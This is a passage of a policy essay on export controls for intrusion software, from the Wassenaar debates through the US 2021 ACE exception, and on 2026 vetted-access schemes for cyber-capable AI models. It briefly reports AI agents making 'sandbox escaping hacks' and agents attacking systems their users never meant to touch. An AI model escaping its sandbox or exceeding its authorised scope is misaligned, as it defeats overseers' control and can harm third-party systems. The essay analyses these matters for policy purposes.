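Anderson and the five groups agreed with industry that the draft was too broad, and they wanted BIS to narrow the rule while keeping its purpose. They argued that the definition ignored differences between the surveillance trade and ordinary security work. Surveillance suites are expensive, sellers market them to police and intelligence agencies at specialised trade fairs, and customers rely on the seller to keep them working as computer makers improve their defences. A government that loses its supplier therefore loses that support. This partly answers Mulholland, who showed the hearing the 40 lines of code that exploited the Heartbleed flaw as evidence that anyone could easily copy such things. His point applies much less to a product with a support contract than to a single exploit.

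They also argued that controls force companies to disclose their customers, which helps governments and the public hold those companies to account even when no licence is refused. They warned BIS against trying to regulate every digital threat through export law, and thought criminal law was the better tool against gangs.

The groups' proposed changes would have regulated exports more by customer than by code. BIS would restore the mass-market exception and grant long-lasting licences for testing tools going to non-government users. It would apply the technology entry only to government, military and police customers, and drop the undefined language about rootkits and zero-days. It would also ask applicants for their advertising material, since a company selling to secret police describes its product differently from one selling to banks. The groups wanted stricter treatment of surveillance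 products than BIS had proposed. They opposed favourable review even for allied governments, and wanted BIS to presume denial for any customer with a record of human-rights violations.

A customer test has gaps. The groups noted that some repressive states spy through telephone companies, which the US definition of a government customer excluded, and they asked BIS to change the definition. An exporter can also be deceived about who will use a product. Still, this approach would have removed the licence requirement for most of the defensive tasks that industry described, while keeping it for business like Hacking Team's.

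The State Department defended the controls on different grounds. Van Diepen (2016), in *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*, conceded that the first American version had "missed the mark". He argued that most other members had applied the controls for over a year "without apparent controversy", so the United States could probably find a workable version too. At the hearing he compared the controls with those on dangerous pathogens. Governments had found it worthwhile to control the export of pathogens, he said, even though some can be dug up in a back garden and multiply by themselves. The comparison shows that a control need not be airtight to be worth having. But few honest laboratories have to send a pathogen abroad within hours to stop an outbreak, while defenders regularly have to share information about a flaw abroad that quickly.

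### Wassenaar's wording and Washington's

The two sides disagreed most about whether the United States could solve the problem alone. BIS could rewrite the American draft if the problem lay there, but all 41 members would have to agree to any change in the 2013 text.

| Defensive task | What caught it | Could BIS have fixed it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher abroad explains a flaw to an American vendor | Wassenaar's technology entry, as applied by the researcher's own government | No |
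| An American researcher explains an exploit to a foreign colleague | The technology entry; BIS added the presumption of denial | Mostly, with an exception for such exchanges |
| A multinational tests its own offices and products | Both software and technology entries; BIS offered no exception for transfers inside a company | Mostly, for exports from the United States |
| A company sells or carries penetration-testing tools abroad | The software entry; BIS removed the mass-market exception and presumed denial for zero-day support | Largely |
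| A vendor ships endpoint security software | The definition, if the product meets both parts | Partly, by restoring the mass-market exception and publishing a narrower reading |

Much of the worst damage therefore came from American choices. The draft dropped an exemption that Wassenaar allowed and added a presumption against zero-day tools that Wassenaar did not require. Anderson and the groups warned that such additions would burden American companies without serving human rights, because most makers of surveillance software were based elsewhere.

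But the industry witnesses were right that a better American rule would not remove other countries' restrictions. Vendors depend on reports from abroad, and a researcher in Poland has to follow Polish law. When Representative Robin Kelly asked Mulholland whether an exemption for transfers inside a company would be enough, he said it would help at home but would do nothing for those reports. The same applies to any restriction on sharing between defenders, since a government can exempt only what its own rules forbid.

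### Withdrawal and renegotiation

Commerce abandoned the draft. Ruohonen and Kimppa date the withdrawal to July 2015, the month comments closed. Wolf told Congress in January 2016 that officials would not make the proposal final but had not decided what to do next. By then, more than 100 members of Congress had written to Susan Rice, the president's national security adviser, asking her to step in.

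Testimony at the hearing also explained how the mistake happened. Before agreeing to the 2013 text, Commerce had shown the original idea to its technical advisory committees of industry volunteers, who raised no objection. McGuire said that to her knowledge no cybersecurity company had sat on the committees, and that the wording they saw was not what Wassenaar adopted. Wolf said there had been a committee with expertise in the subject and that it now had more. Ganzer said she would probably have negotiated differently if she had known what industry later told her.

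On 1 March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker replied to a letter from the Information Technology Industry Council and 11 other trade associations, saying that the United States would ask Wassenaar to remove the controls on technology for developing intrusion software (WTTL, 2016). She promised only further talks, at home and with the other members, about the tools themselves, and said Commerce would ask for comments before writing any new rule on these controls. An official told WTTL that the government would weigh the benefits of controlling purpose-built tools against the harm to American security work. The EFF called the decision an important victory but warned that 40 other governments still had to agree. The members did not agree to the removal in December 2016, and they did not accept exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response until a year later.

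## The exemptions of 2017 to 2022 and what the controls achieved

In December 2017 the Wassenaar members kept their controls on intrusion tools but exempted the two activities that defenders had worried about most, reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The United States adopted the revised controls in October 2021 and added a licence exception, so most defenders did not need to apply for a licence. By then some other members had applied the original controls for about seven years, which was long enough to look for effects on researchers and spyware companies, but there is little evidence on either.

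### What the members changed in 2017

After complaints that security companies had had no say in the 2013 text, the United States brought two practitioners into the renegotiation: Iain Mulholland, the VMware witness at the 2016 House hearing, and Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who founded Luta Security. Moussouris writes in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that they both attended every meeting of the technical experts from June 2016 and helped clarify the wording, without representing any US government department.

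The most important change concerned the entry on technology, which covers unpublished information for developing intrusion software. The members exempted information that people exchange for either of two purposes:

- *Vulnerability disclosure* means identifying a vulnerability, reporting it to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.
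- *Cyber incident response* means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people or organisations responsible for dealing with it.

Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why. They therefore avoid a problem raised by critics of the 2013 text, who had argued that no description of what code does could separate a tester from an intruder. Under the new definitions, Mulholland's Polish researcher would not need a licence to send VMware her notes on making an exploit work, and VMware would not need one to pass the notes to its engineers in India. She would still need a licence to sell the same notes abroad to a broker who supplies spyware companies, because the broker would not use them to fix the vulnerability.

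The members also narrowed the entries on tools. The 2013 text covered products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. The new text covers "generation, command and control, or delivery". Sergey Bratus's comment had given the example of a sandbox that exchanges messages with captured malware. Such a sandbox communicates with the malware but does not command it, so it probably fell outside the new entry. Hinck and BIS both date this change to December 2017. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists only a new note to the software entry at that meeting and no change to the equipment entry, so the members may have agreed on the wording in an earlier round.

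The new note exempts software that only delivers updates authorised by a system's owner or operator. Lawyers writing for the Export Compliance Training Institute explain that the controls therefore do not cover antivirus programs that update themselves, but still cover exploit toolkits and penetration-testing tools. The exemption does not cover software designed to update intrusion software, so it would not apply to Symantec's console if the company's security product met the definition of intrusion software.

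The members did not change that definition, although in April 2017 BSA (2017), the software industry's trade body, and a coalition that included Symantec, Microsoft, Intel and FireEye had called it overbroad and asked them to revise it. The exemptions also applied only to information, so a company that wanted to send a testing tool to a foreign client gained little from them.

Defenders who share information welcomed the result. Martijn Grooten, then editor of Virus Bulletin, had worried less about companies that sell attack tools than about people who report flaws or take down botnets (networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely). Many of these defenders work alone or in small firms. In *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, Grooten (2017) said their work was hard enough without export paperwork.

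Moussouris argued that the old wording could have delayed the response to WannaCry, a worm that spread worldwide in May 2017, by days or weeks. But most members already had that wording in their law by then, and she does not report that it delayed anyone. Perhaps responders ignored the controls or did not know about them, or governments chose not to apply them in emergencies. The exemptions were still worth having, because a company with cautious lawyers cannot rely on a government's unwritten tolerance.

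### The American rule of 2021

The United States took almost four more years to adopt the revised entries. In October 2018 BIS brought the 2017 Wassenaar changes into American law but left out the ones on intrusion software. It published a rule for those in the Federal Register (2021) on 21 October 2021. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS revised it that May.

The rule calls the things it controls "cybersecurity items". They fall into three groups:

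- equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software (entries 4A005 and 4D004 in the American numbering), along with software for making such tools;
- technology for developing intrusion software (4E001.c) and for developing, producing or using the tools in the first group (4E001.a);
- systems that search the traffic of a national or large regional internet backbone for particular people and map their contacts (5A001.j), along with related software and technology.

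Exporting anything in the first two groups to any country except Canada requires a licence unless an exception applies, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*.

Many things defenders use fall outside these groups. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* confirms that exploits themselves and anything published remain uncontrolled. University courses open to the general public are also outside the regulations, even if they teach students to break into computers. The rule does not cover scanners that find vulnerabilities without exploiting them, or testing tools that are not designed to avoid detection.

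Commercial testing tools often encrypt the data they send. BIS classifies those tools under its older encryption entries, and their makers can often use ENC, the encryption exception that the 2015 draft would have taken away from them. The October 2021 rule therefore changed less for many established products than its list of categories suggests.

### Licence exception ACE, step by step

BIS created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), for tools and information that the rule does control. An exporter who meets its conditions can send the item without applying for permission or filing anything with BIS. The text of *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, was the same in August 2026 as in May 2022.

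The exporter first looks up the destination in BIS's country groups. Group E contains countries under the strictest American embargoes. Group D contains nearly 50 countries and territories, and its five columns show the reasons for concern: national security (D:1), nuclear weapons (D:2), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missiles (D:4) and American arms embargoes (D:5). A country can appear in several columns. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) lists the membership as of January 2024.

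The exporter then determines the type of recipient. The table shows when ACE covers an intrusion tool from the first group above, based on the 2024 membership.

| Recipient | Most countries, such as Germany and Brazil | Only in D:2, D:3 or D:4, such as Saudi Arabia | In D:1 or D:5, such as China and Vietnam | Group E: Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company or private person | Yes | Yes | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response | No |
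| Bank, insurer, hospital or subsidiary of an American company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government body, or someone acting for one | Yes | No, with narrow exceptions for Israel and Taiwan | No, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus | No |

BIS calls the recipients in the second row "favorable treatment" users. An American maker of testing tools can therefore sell to a private bank in Vietnam without a licence, but needs one to sell to a Vietnamese furniture company for the same routine checks. BIS probably chose these recipients because they hold valuable data and have little reason to spy on others. Power companies, telephone companies and software makers also need testing, but they are not included.

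The narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan let exporters help the national incident-response teams there. Exporters could also send evidence of an intrusion to the local police or courts if the victim was a favoured recipient.

ACE is less restrictive for foreigners inside the United States. The restriction on private recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries does not apply to deemed exports, so an American laboratory can explain a controlled tool to a Chinese graduate student on campus. This removes most of the difficulty Bratus described in 2015 for his own research group. ACE does not cover students who are acting for the Chinese government or are citizens of a Group E country.

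Finally, ACE never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect information or computer systems without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator. BIS thus gave the exception a test of the owner's consent, which the 2013 definition lacked.

The wording refers to the owner's permission, not to whether the intrusion is legal. Police who break into a suspect's phone with a warrant do not have the owner's permission. On a plain reading, an American company that knows its customer plans to do this cannot use ACE, even to supply the police of a close ally, and must apply for a licence.

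### Exploit details for a foreign vendor

Suppose an American security firm finds the flaw in the file-transfer program described earlier, and a company in Germany makes the program. The firm wants to send the vendor a description of the flaw, a malicious file that exploits it, notes on how to make the exploit work reliably, and a tool that generates such files for different versions of the program.

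The description needs no licence because the rule does not control information about the discovery of a flaw. The malicious file needs none because it is intrusion software, which is not on the list. The notes are technology for developing intrusion software, which the entry normally covers. They are exempt here as vulnerability disclosure because the firm is sending them to the vendor responsible for fixing the program so that the vendor can fix it. BIS gives the same answer in its FAQs for an exploit that a researcher sends privately to a foreign vendor on the understanding that nobody will publish it. The 2015 draft rule would have required a licence for the notes.

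Wassenaar exempted only technology, so the exemption doesn't cover the generating tool. For that, the firm has to rely on ACE, which covers a private German company for any purpose other than unauthorised intrusion.

If the vendor were a private company in China, the firm could still send all four. ACE would cover the tool because it is being sent for vulnerability disclosure. If the vendor were acting for the Chinese government, the firm would need a licence for the tool, even to report a flaw. It could still send the notes without a licence, since the technology exemption covers every kind of recipient. The firm would therefore have to find out who owns or directs the vendor before sending the tool, but not before sending the information the vendor most needs.

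A vendor in Iran would be a harder case because ACE is not available there, and the American embargo can require permission even for items that the cybersecurity entries do not cover.

### A testing tool for a foreign government agency

The same firm also sells a penetration-testing platform that delivers exploits to a target machine and then lets the tester control the machine. The software entry covers the platform if it does not encrypt its traffic.

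An agency in Germany could buy the platform under ACE to test its own network. If the firm learned that the agency meant to break into other people's computers, the exception would no longer apply and the firm would need a licence.

An interior ministry in Saudi Arabia could not buy it under ACE for any purpose, because the ministry is a government body in a Group D country. The firm would have to apply for a licence, and officials would decide whether the ministry was likely to test its own systems or spy on critics. Adding encryption would not change this. BIS says that neither ACE nor ENC covers sales to defence, intelligence or state security bodies in Group D countries, and that a firm selling versions with and without encryption should list both on its application. In 2022 BIS also added the bar on known unauthorised use to ENC, because a seller could otherwise have avoided the bar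 by adding encryption to its product.

The rules are looser for testers who do the work themselves. BIS says that running the platform on a foreign client's network from a server in the United States is not an export, and that testers can usually carry their tools abroad on a laptop under another exception. Leaving a copy on the client's network may be an export. The answer on remote testing is hard to reconcile with the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which treated foreigners' remote use of a model as requiring a licence.

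This design would have covered most of the sales that led to the 2013 controls. Of the six countries named earlier as having Hacking Team customers, only Ethiopia was outside Group D in January 2024. The State Department's list of arms embargoes takes precedence over that table, so whether sales to Ethiopia would have been covered depends on that list. For governments outside Group D, the only restriction on American sellers is the bar on known unauthorised use, and a seller may deliberately avoid asking how its product will be used.

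### Objections that remained

BIS received 12 comments on the 2021 rule, far fewer than on the 2015 draft. The exemptions probably explain much of the difference, though some companies may have grown tired of the subject. BIS answered the objections in the Federal Register (2022).

One company said that exporters would have to check whether researchers worked for a government before speaking to them, and that this would discourage cooperation across borders. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check but kept the requirement, because otherwise governments in Group D could obtain controlled items through intermediaries.

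An example in BIS's FAQs shows how the check can complicate ordinary defensive work. An American incident responder plans to train the security staff of a partner company in a D:1 country, which ACE covers. The partner then mentions that a few local officials will attend, perhaps with consultants who advise the government, so the responder now needs a licence.

Others thought the two definitions were too narrow because researchers often share general knowledge about exploitation, with no particular flaw to fix, and the recipient may not be responsible for fixing anything. BIS replied that much of this sharing was never controlled, including descriptions of attackers' techniques and warnings that a product has a flaw.

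That reply leaves out unpublished technology for developing intrusion software, which the entry still covers. ACE lets an American researcher share it privately with colleagues in most countries, so the restriction mainly affects colleagues in places such as China and Vietnam. Publishing the material needs no licence, so, as in 2015, the rule makes it easier to release it to everyone, including attackers, than to share it with one of those colleagues.

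Lawyers disagreed about how useful ACE was. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called it so dependent on the facts of each case that it would help only a narrow subset of exports. Akin Gump thought it authorised most cybersecurity products for most users, but called its provisions some of the most complicated in the American export rules. The text supports Akin Gump on breadth, since an exporter to a private company in Germany or Brazil need only consider the intended use. DLA Piper's point applies more to exports to Group D, where the exporter may need to establish what the recipient does, why it wants the item and who owns it. Under the May 2022 revision, for instance, a telephone company counts as a government body if a government controls 25 percent of its voting shares.

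Large companies can hire people to answer such questions. Fenwick's *Being a White Hat Hacker Just Got Tougher* warned that vulnerability researchers and bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, might also be affected. An individual researcher is more likely to avoid a doubtful export than to pay a lawyer for an opinion on it.

BIS estimated that the paperwork would cost $2,520 a year. It expected 170 new licence applications, allowed 29.6 minutes for each and valued the time at $30 an hour. It based 120 of the applications on actual shipments in 2020 of items in existing categories. For the new categories, it divided the value of all American exports of telecommunications and computer services by an assumed average shipment of $40,000, then assumed that 0.03 percent of the resulting shipments would need an application. It did not explain how it chose that percentage.

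One commenter called the total a gross underestimate. BIS answered that no commenter had supplied data or an alternative figure. The estimate leaves out the time exporters spend deciding whether they need a licence, which is probably most of the work for a rule this complicated. It also leaves out the sales and collaborations that people abandon.

Neither the 2021 rule nor the 2022 revision included measurements of what had happened in the countries that already had the controls. BIS could have asked foreign vendors whether reports had slowed, or asked other governments how many licences they had refused and to whom. Without such figures, anyone judging the controls has to rely on individual cases.

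### HP and the Tokyo hacking contest

The clearest documented case of harm to research came in 2015, when HP withdrew from the mobile Pwn2Own contest it had planned to hold that November at the PacSec conference in Tokyo. Pwn2Own researchers win money by using unreported flaws to break into phones or browsers. HP sponsored the contest through its Zero Day Initiative, which bought details of flaws and passed them to the manufacturers.

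The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, announced HP's withdrawal on a security mailing list on 2 September. Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called it the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new Wassenaar wording. HP blamed the difficulty of getting import and export licences in real time, according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Trend Micro's *HP Pulls Out of Hacking Contest, Citing Changes to Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that details of a flaw found at the contest would pass immediately from the researcher to HP and then to the manufacturer. Each step could cross a border or reach someone of another nationality.

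*Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions* (Goodin, 2015) reports Ruiu's claim that HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the changes. If that is right, HP spent about 400 times as much on one decision as BIS later expected the whole country to spend on forms in a year. The comparison is rough, because HP was dealing with Japan's version of the 2013 text, which had no exemptions. But it shows that much of the cost of an unclear rule can come before anyone applies for a licence.

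Other facts suggest that the harm was limited. HP had sponsored Pwn2Own in Vancouver that spring, as Threatpost reported. Canada is also a Wassenaar member, so the obstacle was Japan's implementation of the agreement. Ruiu held a contest in Tokyo without HP. The Zero Day Initiative brought Mobile Pwn2Own back to Tokyo in October 2016, more than a year before the exemptions. By then HP had sold the initiative to Trend Micro, a Japanese security company. Trend Micro may have found it easier to deal with Japanese officials, or its lawyers may have read the rules less strictly.

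The 2017 exemptions closely fit these exchanges. The Zero Day Initiative coordinates repairs, manufacturers carry them out, and BIS names the organisers of bug bounties among the recipients who can qualify. A sponsor in HP's position today could make a good case to its lawyers that the exemptions apply, at least to information.

We can infer little about smaller players from HP's withdrawal, which made the news because the company and the contest were famous. A student's decision not to write to a foreign vendor would go unnoticed. The best evidence that the controls did little to deter researchers is that VMware kept receiving reports from Europe, but this is also weak, because nobody knows how many it would have received without the controls.

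### Hacking Team, FinFisher and the spyware market

Licensing can restrain a spyware company only if officials know what it sells and to whom. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) reports that Ethiopia's government used software from Gamma, the company behind FinFisher, to spy on a citizen in Maryland. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, rather than the American government, discovered the spying.

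In the spring of 2016, Italy's economic development ministry revoked Hacking Team's general export licence, so the company needed separate permission for each sale outside the European Union. Its business declined, and in 2019 another Italian firm bought control of it and renamed it Memento Labs.

Hacking Team had other troubles besides the loss of its licence. The leak of July 2015 had exposed its source code, exploits and customer list, which would have made any customer wary of using its product. The leak also prompted the ministry's action, so it is hard to say how much damage the loss of the licence did by itself. The business continued as Memento Labs, and in October 2025 the security company Kaspersky linked Memento's spyware to attacks on organisations in Russia and Belarus.

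The controls had a clearer effect on FinFisher. In 2019 German campaign groups filed a criminal complaint alleging that the company had supplied spyware to Turkey without a licence. Prosecutors in Munich searched its offices in 2020. The company became insolvent in early 2022, and in May 2023 the prosecutors charged four former managers with unlicensed exports. The licence requirement created the offence that let prosecutors act against a seller that earlier exposure had not stopped, although the case took years and started with outsiders who had found the spyware.

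These cases did not shrink the market. Hinck noted in 2018 that reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern governments had continued after the EU adopted the controls, and that the EU was revising its export law in response. The EU finished the revision in 2021 and added a control on unlisted surveillance products that may be used for internal repression. BSA complained in 2017 that the controls had failed to reach their targets in some countries and that governments enforced them very differently. BSA represented companies that wanted narrower controls, but human-rights groups that wanted stricter ones had made a similar criticism of enforcement.

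Israel is an example of why enforcement varied. It is not a Wassenaar member, but its law adopts the Wassenaar lists automatically. Hinck writes that Israel substantially reduced the scope and strength of its licence requirements in 2016. The Israeli company NSO Group, which became better known than Hacking Team or FinFisher had ever been, obeyed the licensing system. The defence ministry granted export licences for the company's sales of its Pegasus phone spyware to governments abroad.

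In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its cybersecurity rule, the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or software without a licence. ACE restricts what American companies sell to foreign governments, whereas the Entity List can constrain a foreign spyware company that sells nothing from the United States, by making it harder for the company to buy the American technology it depends on.

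## Vetted access to cyber-capable models in 2026

The 2021 US rule on intrusion tools requires exporters to find out who will receive a tool and what they want it for. In 2026, AI developers began asking their own customers the same questions. OpenAI started vetting users in February. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. OpenAI and Google also reserved the least restricted versions of their strongest models for customers they had vetted.

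Vetting lets a developer judge the customer as well as the code, as Anderson and the human-rights groups urged BIS to do in 2015. It also leaves a private company to decide who counts as a defender.

### The head-start argument

According to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, the best models a year before Mythos Preview could spot security flaws but not reliably exploit them. Mythos Preview was the first model to break consistently through the sandboxes of modern browsers and operating systems, and the only one in Anthropic's tests to take full control of a system.

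In June, Anthropic warned that rivals would probably catch up within six to twelve months, perhaps without equivalent safeguards, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. The case for withholding the model is that if the people who maintain widely used software get it first, they can use that time to find and repair the flaws it can detect, leaving fewer for an attacker who later obtains an equal model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives this as the purpose of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) makes much the same case.

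The argument for vetted access fails if attackers get the model, or an equally good one, before defenders finish the repairs. It also fails for any software that nobody in the selected group looks after.

Defenders who get access later also have a shorter head start. If rivals caught up six to twelve months after June 2026, attackers might have equal tools sometime between December 2026 and June 2027. An organisation admitted to Glasswing in April would then have had eight to fourteen months, but an independent researcher who first got a Mythos model in October would have had only two to eight. Rivals can lengthen the head start by restricting their own models, as OpenAI and Google have done. The release of an equally strong open-weight model would end it immediately.

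OpenAI bases its level of caution on test results. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities first published in December 2023, has a "High" level for cyber ability and a "Critical" level above it. OpenAI rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In the summer of 2026, it announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities in one of its models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) indicates that the model was Astra.

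*News OpenAI Cyber Restrictions 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos "fear-based marketing" and that some security researchers thought Anthropic exaggerated the model's abilities. OpenAI then restricted its own cyber model in much the same way. The developers do have a commercial interest. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI sees security products as an important way to win business customers.

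The charge of exaggeration now looks weak, though. In November OpenAI reported that researchers using its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They had also written working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. The Linux exploits help only someone who already has ordinary access to a machine, but they could give that person complete control of it. A July study using GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for less than a fifth as many Linux flaws.

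### Project Glasswing

Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. They included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). In June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries. Many worked in energy, water, health care, communications or hardware, sectors with few members in the first group, and some were government bodies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security criteria, and Anthropic did not publish their names.

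By then, Tolomia reports, members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. If the first 50 organisations found nearly all of them, each had about 200 to deal with on average.

That figure is for flaws found, and the evidence on repairs is piecemeal. In March 2026, before Glasswing started, Mozilla shipped fixes for flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. Google fixed a serious flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, which OpenAI had found with its GPT-5.6-Cyber model. But OpenAI said in August that it was still working with others to disclose and repair a much larger set, including over 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel. The developers have shown that early access turns up many serious flaws, but not what share of them defenders have fixed.

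At first, Glasswing also required members to keep their findings inside the programme. Read literally, that rule would have stopped a bank from reporting a flaw to a software supplier that was not a member. Anthropic changed the rule shortly before the June expansion, and members can now share findings with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public if they follow the usual standards for responsible disclosure.

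In banking, access for a few institutions helped others indirectly. Large American banks with access to Mythos hurried to deal with the flaws it found, and community and regional banks without access received some of the findings. The smaller banks learned about weaknesses in software they shared with the large ones, but could not use the model to check their own systems. Even Glasswing's members lost Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, when Anthropic withdrew it from everyone because of the June export directive.

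### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Organisations outside Glasswing could apply to a second scheme. Until 6 October 2026 it had a single tier, which loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. Anthropic then replaced this with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later Mythos models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

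| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, ranking and validating reported flaws | Penetration testing, building attack tools, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
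| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main security conditions | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but high demand is causing delays | None |

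The programme is for people whose work the classifiers block, such as malware analysts. People who only review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts do not need it, because they can already use the public models for this work.

Individual applicants show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and all applicants describe the work they want to do. Red Team applicants also have to prove that they do offensive testing professionally. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation, or with recent credit in its own name for a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An in-house team needs evidence of its employer's security programme and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

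The login and key rules guard against a different danger, outsiders stealing a genuine customer's access. An access key is a secret string that lets a program use the model, so a thief who finds one in a leaked file can use the model too. Replacing keys weekly limits how long a stolen one works. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived keys. Anthropic also stores members' requests and answers to look for misuse, unless the organisation has an exemption. Every tier still forbids some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

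In an October version of the same page, Anthropic said it may turn down an organisation whose main business is not defensive or whose identity it cannot confirm. It also considers the laws an applicant operates under and the risk that someone will divert the model or compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic names no countries, but a firm whose government can order it to share its tools would presumably have difficulty getting access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

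These tests, like those in licence exception ACE, depend on who the recipient is and whom it works for. But ACE's conditions are in a published regulation with lists of countries, so an exporter can work out in advance whether the exception applies. An applicant to Anthropic can only guess how the company will weigh its factors.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, "in collaboration with the US government", but does not explain whether officials can veto one. A foreign electricity company that wants the least restricted version to test its own grid therefore has to go through a review involving American officials, even though it is asking a private company for a commercial service. Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

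### OpenAI's Daybreak

On 10 August 2026, OpenAI introduced two named tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, based on its earlier division between examining flaws and exploiting them. They correspond roughly to Anthropic's Defense and Red Team tiers.

The two tiers remove different safeguards. Blue switches off the filters that screen cybersecurity requests, but the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. Red adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. OpenAI measured the effect with a set of requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting round a login:

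| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as the public gets it | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (Red) | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Red) | 95.0% |

The 2.0% shows that Blue barely helps a defender who needs a working exploit. It is weak evidence about the everyday work Blue is meant for, because OpenAI built the test from the kind of request its ordinary models refuse. The result for GPT-5.5-Cyber supports practitioners' complaint, which OpenAI accepted, that even people it had approved for offensive testing kept running into refusals.

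One of OpenAI's examples shows why checking Red customers matters. OpenAI asked for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies, which can keep a user logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote it. A tester can use such a program to show a client what an intruder could take, but it would be just as useful to a thief.

Blue's coverage lags behind OpenAI's newest releases. According to OpenAI, as of the end of November Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. It reduced them on GPT-6 Astra only for users whose organisation also had Red approval, although OpenAI was testing wider access to Astra for defensive work. Anthropic's lowest tier, by contrast, includes its newest Mythos model.

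OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth cyber model of the year, on 5 November. It went first to a small number of Red customers, and OpenAI planned to extend it to all of them within weeks, but it still required separate approval at the end of the month. OpenAI had trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set, after what *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) calls a summer of "sandbox escaping hacks". Vetting cannot prevent such accidents, because an honest customer's agent may attack something the customer never meant it to touch.

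Google has a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, which Shao reports offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards.

OpenAI has been more willing than Anthropic to supply military bodies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, describes how NATO's Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to the models. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month (tokens are the fragments of text by which developers measure use). That is heavy use, but it does not show how many flaws NATO found or fixed.

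ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, provides better evidence. According to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026), ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and fixes for all four are available. ENISA and CERT-EU, the incident-response team for EU institutions, also reviewed 27 software projects with several AI models. The maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 possible flaws as genuine. This suggests that vetted defenders can report flaws without sending maintainers many false alarms, although the review covered source code, not running systems.

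### Who is left out

Independent researchers can get the lower tier from either company but cannot apply for the higher one. OpenAI and Anthropic both require individuals to have a paid plan and pass an identity check, and OpenAI also requires a physical security key. These are small obstacles for a professional. Exclusion from the higher tier matters more, because a lone researcher with Defense Access is allowed to validate a flaw but not to develop the exploit that often persuades a vendor to act.

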